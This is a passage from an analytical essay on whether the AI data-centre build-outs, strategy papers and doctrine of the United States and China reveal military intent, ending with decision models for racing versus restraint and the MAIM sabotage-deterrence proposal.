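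However, the $118 billion figure leaves out much of the revenue from AI. Meta uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, so the benefit appears in its advertising revenue. The cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft together earn about $317 billion a year, more than the five-year example requires. But some of that is unrelated to AI, and some comes from AI developers who rent computers from the two companies, so an analyst can't just add it to the $118 billion. Some of the investment is also unrelated to AI. About $51 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter was for its cloud business.

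Comparing AI spending with commercial demand is therefore far too imprecise to reveal a military programme. If a government secretly used $10 billion of this computing equipment, that would be 1.4 per cent of $730 billion, and half the gap between the low and high ends of the companies' own forecasts. The Pentagon's contracts with four AI developers, worth at most $800 million in total, come to about 0.1 per cent of the same $730 billion.

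Spending beyond commercial demand could reveal military use only if the armed forces used the computers without paying the normal price. If they paid the normal price, their payments would count as revenue and make the build-out look slightly more commercial.

### Why companies build too much

A company may build ahead of demand because it expects demand to grow. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Anyone who had judged its computing needs by its sales in autumn 2025 would have seen a large excess of capacity, but customers would have used much of it within months.

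Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is 13 times its current yearly revenue. It has an ordinary business reason for making long commitments, since computing bought at short notice costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. The company blamed a quarterly operating loss mainly on these short-notice purchases. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

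AI revenue would have to grow by about 57 per cent a year to get from $118 billion to $292 billion in two years. The two developers have recently grown faster than that, but the revenue required is also rising. If the companies invest $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, that year's spending alone would require another $400 billion in annual revenue on the same assumptions.

Expectations can also be wrong. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly grew in October and November, and ended up nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook. They largely blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the figures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If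 its sales stayed flat, some large data centres might be half-empty because people preferred another chatbot.

Companies that fear losing to competitors can build too much even when they all forecast the total market correctly. Suppose that four companies each build enough to serve 40 per cent of the market, because each expects to win that much or fears being unable to serve the customers it wins. Together they would build 160 per cent of what the market needs. This somewhat resembles the security dilemma, with market share in place of safety. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* calls the race the biggest arms race in economic history, but the phrase refers only to Amazon, Microsoft and their rivals repeatedly outspending each other.

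Investors may also have been too optimistic. In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they had customers for, which can be explained without a military plan. The signs of a bubble are at least as strong this time. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that five large technology companies invested $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big builders to announce a cut within six months. But PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives who buy AI services for large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

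Much of the money for further building will have to come from lenders. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's expects six American companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. But they generated $644 billion of cash, after dividends, in the year to June. Lenders and shareholders can misjudge a market, but they have no reason to pay for a secret military reserve. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results, partly because shareholders thought it was spending too much.

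Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, about three times its total planned investment for 2026. An analyst in Beijing might suspect that the Memphis site has a military purpose, because SpaceX has long worked for the American military. The spending could also be commercial, since Anthropic and Cursor use the company's chips there commercially and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June to investors who want a return. The size of the plan doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

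### China's empty data centres

The argument seems to have more support in China, because the state pays for more of the construction and many of the computing centres are underused. 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that by June 2026 the country had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. A research institute at the server maker Inspur put their average utilisation at about 30 per cent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that users used only 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 (a card-hour is one chip for one hour).

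These averages hide big differences. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no card in its cloud was idle. Zheng Zheng, an industry executive, told a conference in Shanghai in November that China had both a surplus and a shortage of computing (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). Chinese companies also rent and build data centres in South-East Asia, partly because they can't get enough good chips at home, which suggests that the empty centres in western China don't meet their needs.

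"Utilisation" can mean several things too. 虎嗅's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five, including how many racks contain equipment, how heavily the chips are used and how much of the capacity earns revenue. It cites a data centre with about 1,000 chips in a western city where less than half the racks were full and the installed servers were less than 30 per cent used, so customers were using under 15 per cent of the planned capacity. The article also traces the claim that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle to a JPMorgan report, and objects that the figure mixes AI centres with ordinary ones.

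Local politics explains much of the overbuilding. According to 虎嗅's article on the 500 centres, higher authorities judge local governments by the money they invest, the racks they install and the computing power they can claim, while companies care about how many chip-hours they sell and what each answer costs them. Officials can therefore do well by opening a centre that isn't commercially viable. Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, at one point planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Many planners in 2023 and 2024 also expected companies to train their own large models, but most wanted only to adapt or run existing ones.

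Local governments also hoped for economic gains. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* describes a poor south-western province that wanted investment and a use for its surplus solar and wind power. Guizhou has one of the heaviest public debt burdens in China, which TechRadar's *China is shifting its new data centers to rural Eastern locations* attributes largely to infrastructure spending and incentive schemes. The province had already borrowed to build roads and bridges, so a secret military motive is not needed to explain why it would borrow for data centres.

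Subsidies are slightly better evidence of what the state wants. Tom's Hardware reports in *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces* that several western provinces offer AI companies steep discounts on electricity if they use Chinese chips. If electricity is only about 5 per cent of the cost, the discount can't explain why a company builds at all, but the condition attached to it is informative, because a government that wanted only cheap computing would not care who made the chips. China wants to depend less on American technology. This is certainly a strategic aim, but a country that feared American export controls would have it whether or not it planned to attack anyone.

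Low utilisation at the empty centres is weak evidence against secret military use of their chips, because the chips would be busy if the army were using the capacity that customers didn't want. We can infer very little from it about chips that the statistics leave out. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, yet 虎嗅 puts the yearly output of one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, at up to 2.6 million AI chips. The card-hour figure must therefore cover only part of the country's computing, and an army's own clusters would probably be in the part it misses.

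The state could still be keeping idle data centres as a wartime reserve. Many are small, scattered and hard to run as a single system, so they would be poorly suited to training a large model. They would be more useful to an army that only wanted to run finished models. But officials who wanted a reserve would presumably fill the racks. In one new hall in western China, designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, less than 20 per cent of the racks had any equipment.

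Ulanqab, where the analyst in Washington began, has plenty of customers. 虎嗅 lists it among the cities that attract companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and reports that its running and planned data centres totalled 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026. Some of the planned centres may never be built. Still, the analyst can't cite a lack of commercial interest there as evidence of strategic intent, and the Chinese sites that do lack it are mostly too empty to be much use to anyone.

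National totals would be even less useful for judging intent. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026. The four American companies' plans make up about three-quarters of that. By the logic of the excess argument, the United States would have more spending that commercial demand doesn't explain, though private investors provide most of the money there.

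### What would be better evidence?

An observer could learn more about a state's intent from who gets the computing power than from how much of it there is. One useful sign would be capacity that an owner reserves for the state and doesn't sell to anyone else. Epoch AI's estimate of $26.5 billion for the 700-megawatt Ulanqab campus implies a cost of about $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. With a five-year life and a 50 per cent margin, an owner who reserved 100 megawatts would give up about $1.5 billion of revenue a year. In a half-empty western park, the owner would give up almost no revenue, because the reserved capacity would probably have gone unsold anyway.

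Reserved compute is therefore much better evidence where commercial customers are queuing. It would show that the state wanted guaranteed capacity enough to pay for it, or to make the owner pay. It would not by itself show military use, because weather forecasters, health ministries and national laboratories also want computers available on demand. If the defence ministry held the reservation, military use would be nearly certain, but its purpose would still be unclear. The contract might also be secret, and the owner could describe the empty capacity as spare.

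Sites without outside customers are easier to misread. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) notes that Meta has no public cloud business to rent out its computers. An observer might therefore find no outside customers at its data centres, even though its advertising business explains them. A lack of outside customers becomes a useful sign when the operator has no products of its own and its chips are heavily used, which satellite images of the cooling equipment may help to establish. Somebody must then be using the chips for something other than sales. That could be an army or an intelligence service, but it could also be a research institute or a young company still training its first model. At the empty Chinese centres, a lack of customers shows only a lack of demand.

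Subsidies that continue after an industry has failed commercially are better evidence of strategic intent than subsidies at the start. Many governments will subsidise an industry they expect to succeed, but a government that keeps paying after the customers have left must want something besides revenue. Its aim may still not be strategic, since it may want to protect jobs or avoid admitting a mistake. In 2009 the American government rescued General Motors mainly to protect the economy, although the company had built tanks in the Second World War.

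How the money is spent can help to separate these motives. An official judged by the number of racks installed gets credit for building a centre, but hardly any for running it at full power for years or replacing its chips as they age. A state that kept a centre with no customers running at full power for years and replaced its ageing chips would probably be using the computing. If the money came from the defence budget, that would be strong evidence of military use, though not of a plan to attack. But an observer would have to wait three to six years, on the chip lifetimes used above, for the first chips to need replacing, and the state could have been using them all that time.

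## Can strategy papers, speeches and doctrine be believed?

Governments also announce what they want AI for, often years before they have it. A strategy paper can give earlier warning than a contract or a row of replaced chips. It is also the easiest sign to fake, because a government can write whatever it likes.

### Why words are weak evidence

A state that plans an attack gains by sounding peaceful, because its victim may then arm more slowly. In May 1933 Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany would disarm completely if its neighbours did the same, although he had already told his generals that he wanted to rearm. A peaceful leader could have given much the same speech, so foreign listeners learned little from it.

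Peaceful governments also have reasons to sound aggressive. A minister who wants a bigger budget needs a threat to point to, and a weak state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961 American satellites had found only a handful of working intercontinental missile launchers, but the boast had already helped persuade Americans that they needed many more missiles.

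Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is hostile, and that 98 per cent of peaceful governments and 95 per cent of hostile ones would declare that their AI is for the good of humanity. Hearing that declaration would lower the observer's estimate to 29 per cent. If 60 per cent of hostile governments and 40 per cent of peaceful ones would talk of dominating AI, hearing such talk would raise the estimate from 30 to 39 per cent. The estimate would not rise if the speaker was asking a parliament for money and a peaceful minister would have been as likely as a hostile one to say the same thing.

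### When words tell an observer more

Leaders have less reason to mislead their own staff than to mislead foreigners. In November 1937 Hitler told a few senior commanders and ministers that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia, and his adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, wrote an account of the meeting. Historians dispute how firm the plan was, but the account is far better evidence than the Reichstag speech. British ministers could not read it until after the war.

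Doctrine, the official account of how armed forces intend to fight, is informative when it determines what soldiers practise and what officers buy. An army can write about every kind of war, but its training time is limited. A brigade that spends a month learning to work with drone swarms has a month less to train for other things.

A public statement can also be good evidence if the speaker loses support at home by making it. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. The promise upset his generals, and foreigners could later check whether the troops had gone.

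### What the main texts commit anyone to

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its AI Plus plan to spread AI through the economy, a month after the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Hegseth set out the US military's AI strategy in a January 2026 memo for the Department of War. China has published no equivalent, and its military policy on AI is scattered across texts on military-civil fusion and on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for fighting in which AI helps find targets, make decisions and control weapons.

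| Text | Author and date | Main audience | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military-civil fusion | Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in March 2015, and the State Council applied it to AI in July 2017 | Ministries, provinces, the PLA and industry | Regular contact between civilian and military researchers, and shared facilities and standards |
| "Intelligentized" warfare | A government white paper on defence, July 2019, and Xi's report to the Communist Party congress, October 2022 | Foreign governments and the public for the white paper, the Party for Xi's report | Nothing specific in the white paper. Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, without figures |
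| AI Plus | State Council, dated 21 August 2025 and published on 26 August | Provincial governments and ministries | Over 70% "penetration" of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 |
| AI Action Plan | Three of Trump's advisers, 23 July 2025 | Federal agencies and industry | Recommendations only |
| Defence AI strategy | Hegseth, 9 January 2026 | Senior Pentagon leaders, commanders and agency directors | Seven projects, with monthly reports and first demonstrations within six months |
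| Remarks on AI | Trump, 24–29 September 2026 | Reporters, voters and technology executives | Nothing |

The Action Plan opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is bound to worry Beijing. But the advisers who signed its introduction described the plan's objective as making policy recommendations, and McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) calls its goals nonbinding. A government that wanted only to be safe might also want a lead that nobody could challenge, as Britain did with its navy, though that did not reassure Germany.

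Hegseth's memo deserves more attention because he was writing to people who have to obey him. He gave service chiefs and commanders 30 days to appoint someone to lead the adoption of AI. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. This doctrine commits training and money, so it is strong evidence that American forces will fight with AI. Hegseth also told his staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that AI systems won't reliably do what people intend. Rivals have good reason to believe him and to expect accidents as American forces adopt AI.

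The memo is much weaker evidence of what the United States would use the AI for. The published part refers to adversaries but doesn't name China or any other country. Under Project Grant, the Pentagon is to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". An American planner could read this as better deterrence and a Chinese planner could read it as coercion. The memo also wasn't purely internal. Hegseth expected it to attract engineers, and the Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promised the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

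AI Plus doesn't mention the armed forces, but this is not very reassuring, because the PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, not the State Council, and a civilian plan would probably leave it out anyway. The State Council did ask for greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", a phrase that in China covers keeping the Communist Party in power as well as defence. The plan doesn't define "penetration", so officials could claim to have reached 70 per cent in several ways. Follow-on instructions are a little more concrete. One document on manufacturing, which CSET translated, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in that sector.

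China's 2019 white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon and repeated the country's promise never to seek hegemony. A foreign reader learns little from either statement, because a state preparing for war would have published both too. The PLA's purchases are better evidence of how it hopes to fight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents, which is also the Pentagon's aim.

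### What Trump and Xi said

Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September, shortly before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. During the visit, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Two days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Trump said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was leading by a lot. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that on 29 September he promised never to stifle AI and said there would be no second place.

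Trump and Xi were each saying what suited their country's position. Shared limits favor the country that is behind over the one in front. Trump could therefore reject limits without planning an attack, and Xi could ask for them while preparing for war.

By November Trump sounded different. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, he spoke of "moderate regulations" and joint guardrails, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. By contrast, Joe Biden and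 Xi made a joint statement in November 2024 on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

Bessent's own versions of the agreement also differ. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then said later in the interview that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A commander could satisfy the second version by approving an operation and then letting AI choose every target. That version would also allow the military to expand its use of AI and drones, which Frudd reports is the purpose of the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September.

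### Is China racing for artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Some Americans expect whoever builds it first to gain a lead that nobody else can close. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI, "super intelligence". If that is right, a Chinese race for AGI would look like an attempt at dominance, while a plan to put AI into factories and hospitals would look like ordinary economic policy.

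American AI companies have promoted the idea that China is racing. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, notes that OpenAI described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that Amodei, head of Anthropic, has urged the United States to reach AGI first. Both companies want electricity, chips and light regulation, so they gain if Washington believes them, but that doesn't make them wrong. Believers can also cite Chinese executives' stated aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions in a country that otherwise talks less about AGI. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 also brought the industry more high-level meetings and promises of investment.

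The sceptics include most of the China specialists cited here. Brookings thinks Chinese developers are racing mainly to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into machines. The Wire China reports that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that some delegates at the annual meeting of China's legislature cheered for an AGI moonshot in 2023, but most considered AGI a distant goal in 2024. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* describes work by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, who call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning that it prioritises spreading AI through the economy.

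The text of AI Plus supports the sceptics less than some of them think. The State Council's plan doesn't mention AGI, but it calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, overlooked this when he told a panel that the plan mentions neither AGI nor chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. A country needs chips to run AI in every factory, and it needs very large clusters mainly to train frontier models. The plan is therefore compatible with both widespread adoption and frontier training, though it devotes far more space to adoption.

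Some of the sceptics' evidence is also getting old. Delegates who thought AGI was distant in 2024 had not seen the models of 2026. China may also be concentrating on adoption because it can't get enough good chips to do anything else, and Brookings itself attributes the strategy partly to constraints on the industry. If so, Beijing might change course once its chips improve. A policy of adoption also doesn't guarantee that people adopt. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys contradict each other on whether China or the United States is ahead.

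China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its intent than its statements. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and thought this was because China was trying to build its own. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and believed that the winner would take everything, would presumably buy every good chip it could get. Bessent had reasons to play down the effect of American chip sales, and Beijing may be holding back because it fears that Washington will cut off the supply or tamper with the chips. Still, if the orders really are low, they fit a long effort to become self-sufficient better than a sprint to AGI.

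The hundreds of computing centres scattered across Chinese provinces also fit a strategy of AI adoption better than a race for AGI. A state short of chips and racing for AGI would put its best ones in one or two places under one or two laboratories. If Beijing started doing that, or took engineers from several companies for a single national project, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than any speech.

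The sceptics seem to be right about the government's declared priorities, and the believers about the ambitions of a few companies. DeepSeek can pursue AGI while the ministries pursue better factories, and Beijing could quickly adopt DeepSeek's goal if the company got close. Neither aim shows whether the country's intent is hostile, because putting AI in every shipyard can also help it build more warships, and it may pursue AGI only because it is afraid of coming second.

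### Does talk of a race create one?

Several critics of American policy argue that race rhetoric helps bring about the race it describes. American officials say that China is racing for AGI, so the United States must get there first. Chinese officials hear this, conclude that Washington wants lasting superiority, and spend more on frontier AI. Americans then point to the spending as proof that they were right. A country that started out wanting better factories could end up racing for AGI because its rival was convinced that it already was.

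Talk of an AI race is common. ChinaTalk quotes the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, warning of an "AI arms race", and notes calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Hegseth's memo also uses the phrase "AI arms race". Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* makes a milder criticism, that talk of a race has obscured what the two countries are competing over.

In 2017, before most of this talk, the State Council had already set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so the strongest version of the argument doesn't fit the dates. AI Plus came out 34 days after the Action Plan, yet it doesn't describe a race with the United States or set an AGI target. That may not mean much, because Beijing had long been working on it. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* traces it back to the government's 2024 work report. Still, Beijing didn't rush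 to answer American rhetoric in kind, at least in public.

The effect of American words on China is also hard to separate from the effect of American actions. Export controls would make China want its own chips even if every American official spoke politely. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that surely mattered more to Beijing than Burgum's metaphor.

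American boasts can start a race even if Beijing discounts them, as it should if words are weak evidence of intent. Hegseth's talk of a race came with deadlines and money, so it changed what American forces will have, and a rival has to respond to that whether or not it believes the speeches. Chinese officials who want bigger budgets can also quote American speeches, even if they privately think the speakers are bluffing. China's spy chief has already named American models as a threat while calling for more controls at home.

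The argument is therefore a plausible account of how a race gets worse, but nobody has shown that rhetoric has changed Chinese policy on AGI. It would help to know whether Chinese officials, in internal documents, justify new spending by citing American speeches or by citing American chips and budgets. If Beijing did set an AGI target, the reasons its officials gave each other would matter more than the announcement.

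### Military-civil fusion, read two ways

In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council asked civilian researchers to join major defence projects and wanted civilian AI to reach the armed forces quickly. It also told research institutes, universities, companies and defence firms to set up regular channels of communication.

In 2020 the US State Department described military-civil fusion as an aggressive strategy to give China the world's most advanced military. An analyst who accepts this description can treat almost any Chinese AI laboratory as part of a hidden military programme, because the policy is supposed to remove the barrier between the civilian and military sectors.

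The instruction about communication suggests that the military and civilian industry were not working closely together, since a government has little reason to order people to talk to each other if they already do. China's state-owned defence firms had long been closed to outsiders, and its leaders had been calling for closer links between military and civilian industry since the 1980s. Xi's policy can therefore be read as an admission that the earlier efforts had failed, and as an attempt to build the kind of links the Pentagon already had. Hegseth's memo includes a plan to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI, which a Chinese analyst could fairly call military-civil fusion too.

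Chinese officials have used the phrase much less in public since about 2020. The decline also fits both readings. The programme may have become more secret, or officials may have dropped a name that was getting Chinese companies and students into trouble abroad.

Both readings could be partly true, since a government can have large military ambitions while its civilian and military sectors are badly connected. But they lead to different expectations. If fusion hides a military programme, leading Chinese AI companies should be doing military work that they don't disclose and can't refuse. If the two sectors are badly connected, the PLA should have to advertise for suppliers, most leading companies should do little military work, and officials should keep complaining about barriers. The PLA's thousands of public contract notices fit the second reading better, as does the government's decision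 in 2018 to let more civilian firms compete without a weapons licence, though neither is evidence about secret work.

If military-civil fusion succeeds, it will become harder to tell whether the state commands civilian industry or has only connected it better to the army, because the army would get supplies quickly in both cases. The army's use of open-weight models doesn't distinguish the two, since it requires no link to the companies that made them. Chips and engineers are a better test because only one user can have them at a time. If Alibaba, whose cloud has almost no idle chips, had to hand thousands of them to the PLA without a contract or payment, that would be hard to explain as a remedy for poor communication. If military researchers instead had to wait their turn and pay the market price, Beijing would still have much work to do on fusion.

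## What follows if intent cannot be read?

An adviser who can't tell whether military-civil fusion hides a weapons programme or a badly connected bureaucracy still has to recommend something. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and a harmful one if the rival turns out to be hostile. The right advice depends on how likely hostility is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Racing or holding back

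Suppose a state can either race, which means building military AI as fast as it can, or hold back. These invented numbers give the cost of each choice:

| | Rival is peaceful | Rival is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | 10 |
| **Race** | 2 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is hostile, the expected loss from holding back is 10*p*. The expected loss from racing is 2(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 2 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.25, so racing is the better choice if the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to be hostile.

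An observer who starts with a 30 per cent estimate that its rival is hostile should therefore race, because the average loss is 2.6 if it races and 3 if it does not. Seeing the rival's civilian build-out raises the estimate to about 31 per cent, which does not change the decision. If the rival is peaceful and started with the same 30 per cent estimate, it makes the same calculation and races too. Although neither state has reasoned badly, each loses 2 when both could have lost nothing.

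Suppose the observer can look for the stronger sign from the earlier example, which hostile states show with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.1. If the observer looks and doesn't find it, the estimate falls to 0.30 × 0.4 divided by (0.30 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.9), or 16 per cent. Holding back is then better than racing, with an average loss of 1.6 compared with about 2.3. Being able to look cuts the overall average loss from 2.6 to about 2.1. The whole reduction comes from cases where the observer finds nothing, because when it finds the sign it races, as it would have done without looking.

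The two analysts who began at 10 and 60 per cent would still disagree after seeing the build-out. By this arithmetic, one should recommend restraint and the other a race. When states cannot read a rival's intent, their decision depends on what they already believed, so unreadable intent does not by itself push them towards racing.

Unlike the states in the example, real governments can choose something between racing and holding back, and they can change course each year. Racing may also convince a peaceful rival that it faces a hostile state, which would raise the cost of racing above 2. The costs matter as much as the probability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would leave less time to make AI safe and could end with humans losing control of it. If that danger raised the costs of racing from 2 and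 4 to 5 and 7, racing would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 62.5 per cent.

### Planning for the worst

Like Jervis, Sarah Kreps expects states that can't tell defence from attack to assume the worst. She writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on how the race for AGI might affect the risk of war, that these states may also come to fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy later. Glaser objected that assuming the worst confuses caution with evidence, but a government could plan for the worst while believing it unlikely.

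Some American advice comes close to this. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the United States can reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without China starting a war to prevent it. It also assumes that the United States would use its lead to improve safety.

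Worst-case planning can focus on AI itself rather than on a rival. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* discusses how disruptive the technology may be, and notes that policymakers often foresaw the forces behind past shocks but didn't plan for their most severe forms. A government could follow that advice by protecting its power grid and hospitals from cyber attack, whatever it thought China intended.

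Two proposals apply the same idea to the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that it depends less on being first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war, which means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

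The decision example shows why resilience is attractive. If better defences cut the harm from wrongly trusting a hostile rival from 10 to 6, racing would be worthwhile only if the chance that the rival was hostile exceeded 50 per cent. An observer who put that chance at 30 per cent could then hold back without learning anything new about the rival. But resilience can also alarm a rival. In the 1970s some American analysts saw Soviet fallout shelters as a sign that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

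### Controlling chips and keeping secrets

If a government can't tell how a rival will use a technology, it can restrict the inputs that every use requires. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, whether or not the buyer had military customers. This makes sense if a chip sold to a bank could end up running a model for the army.

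Most of the burden of US chip export controls falls on civilians. A Chinese official who sees banks, hospitals and online shops losing access to chips could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to hold back China's economy. The United States might well impose the same controls whether it was acting out of fear or seeking permanent supremacy, so they are poor evidence of its intent.

Input controls can also make China harder to assess. Chip sales records help outsiders estimate how much computing power a country has, but American records don't include smuggled chips or chips that China designs and makes itself. The controls may therefore slow a rival's progress while making that progress harder to measure. This tradeoff could be worthwhile for a government that is already confident the rival is hostile, but it is worse for a government still trying to determine whether that is true.

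Rendall and colleagues see the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. The Commerce Department tightened its controls again in November. These changes in policy give Chinese companies a reason to want their own chips even while they are allowed to buy American ones.

States can also respond to uncertainty by hiding more of what they do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider a strategy they call risky, in which the United States would deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge how advanced American AI was and where to strike. This would also deprive a peaceful United States of one way to reassure China, because China's failure to find a threatening program would be reassuring only if China had a good chance of finding one that existed.

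Suppose secrecy cut the chance of seeing the strong sign in a hostile state from 0.6 to 0.15, while the chance in other states stayed at 0.1. An observer who initially put the chance of hostility at 30 per cent and did not see the sign would then lower that estimate to about 29 per cent, still above the threshold for racing.

Kreps suggests a more surprising remedy, developing AGI faster. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. If governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, a quick transition would shorten that period. She also hopes AGI could simulate crises and give rivals a shared forecast of the consequences of, for example, a blockade.

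Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks speed is the danger because companies under pressure cut corners. By 2025, he writes, companies typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back new models for many months.

Kreps's remedy depends on openness, which secretive rivals lack, and she acknowledges that a state that opened up alone could put itself at a disadvantage. Shared forecasts would also do more to prevent misjudged consequences than to reveal hidden plans. Two governments could agree exactly on how a blockade of Taiwan would affect the world economy, and one would still not know whether the other intended to start it.

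### Deterrence by sabotage

Another response is to stop a rival's most dangerous AI projects without trying to establish what they are for. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and answer its critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that nobody could resist, so its rivals would have a strong motive to stop it. The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Under MAIM, rivals would treat this as a red line and threaten to sabotage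 any project that crossed it.

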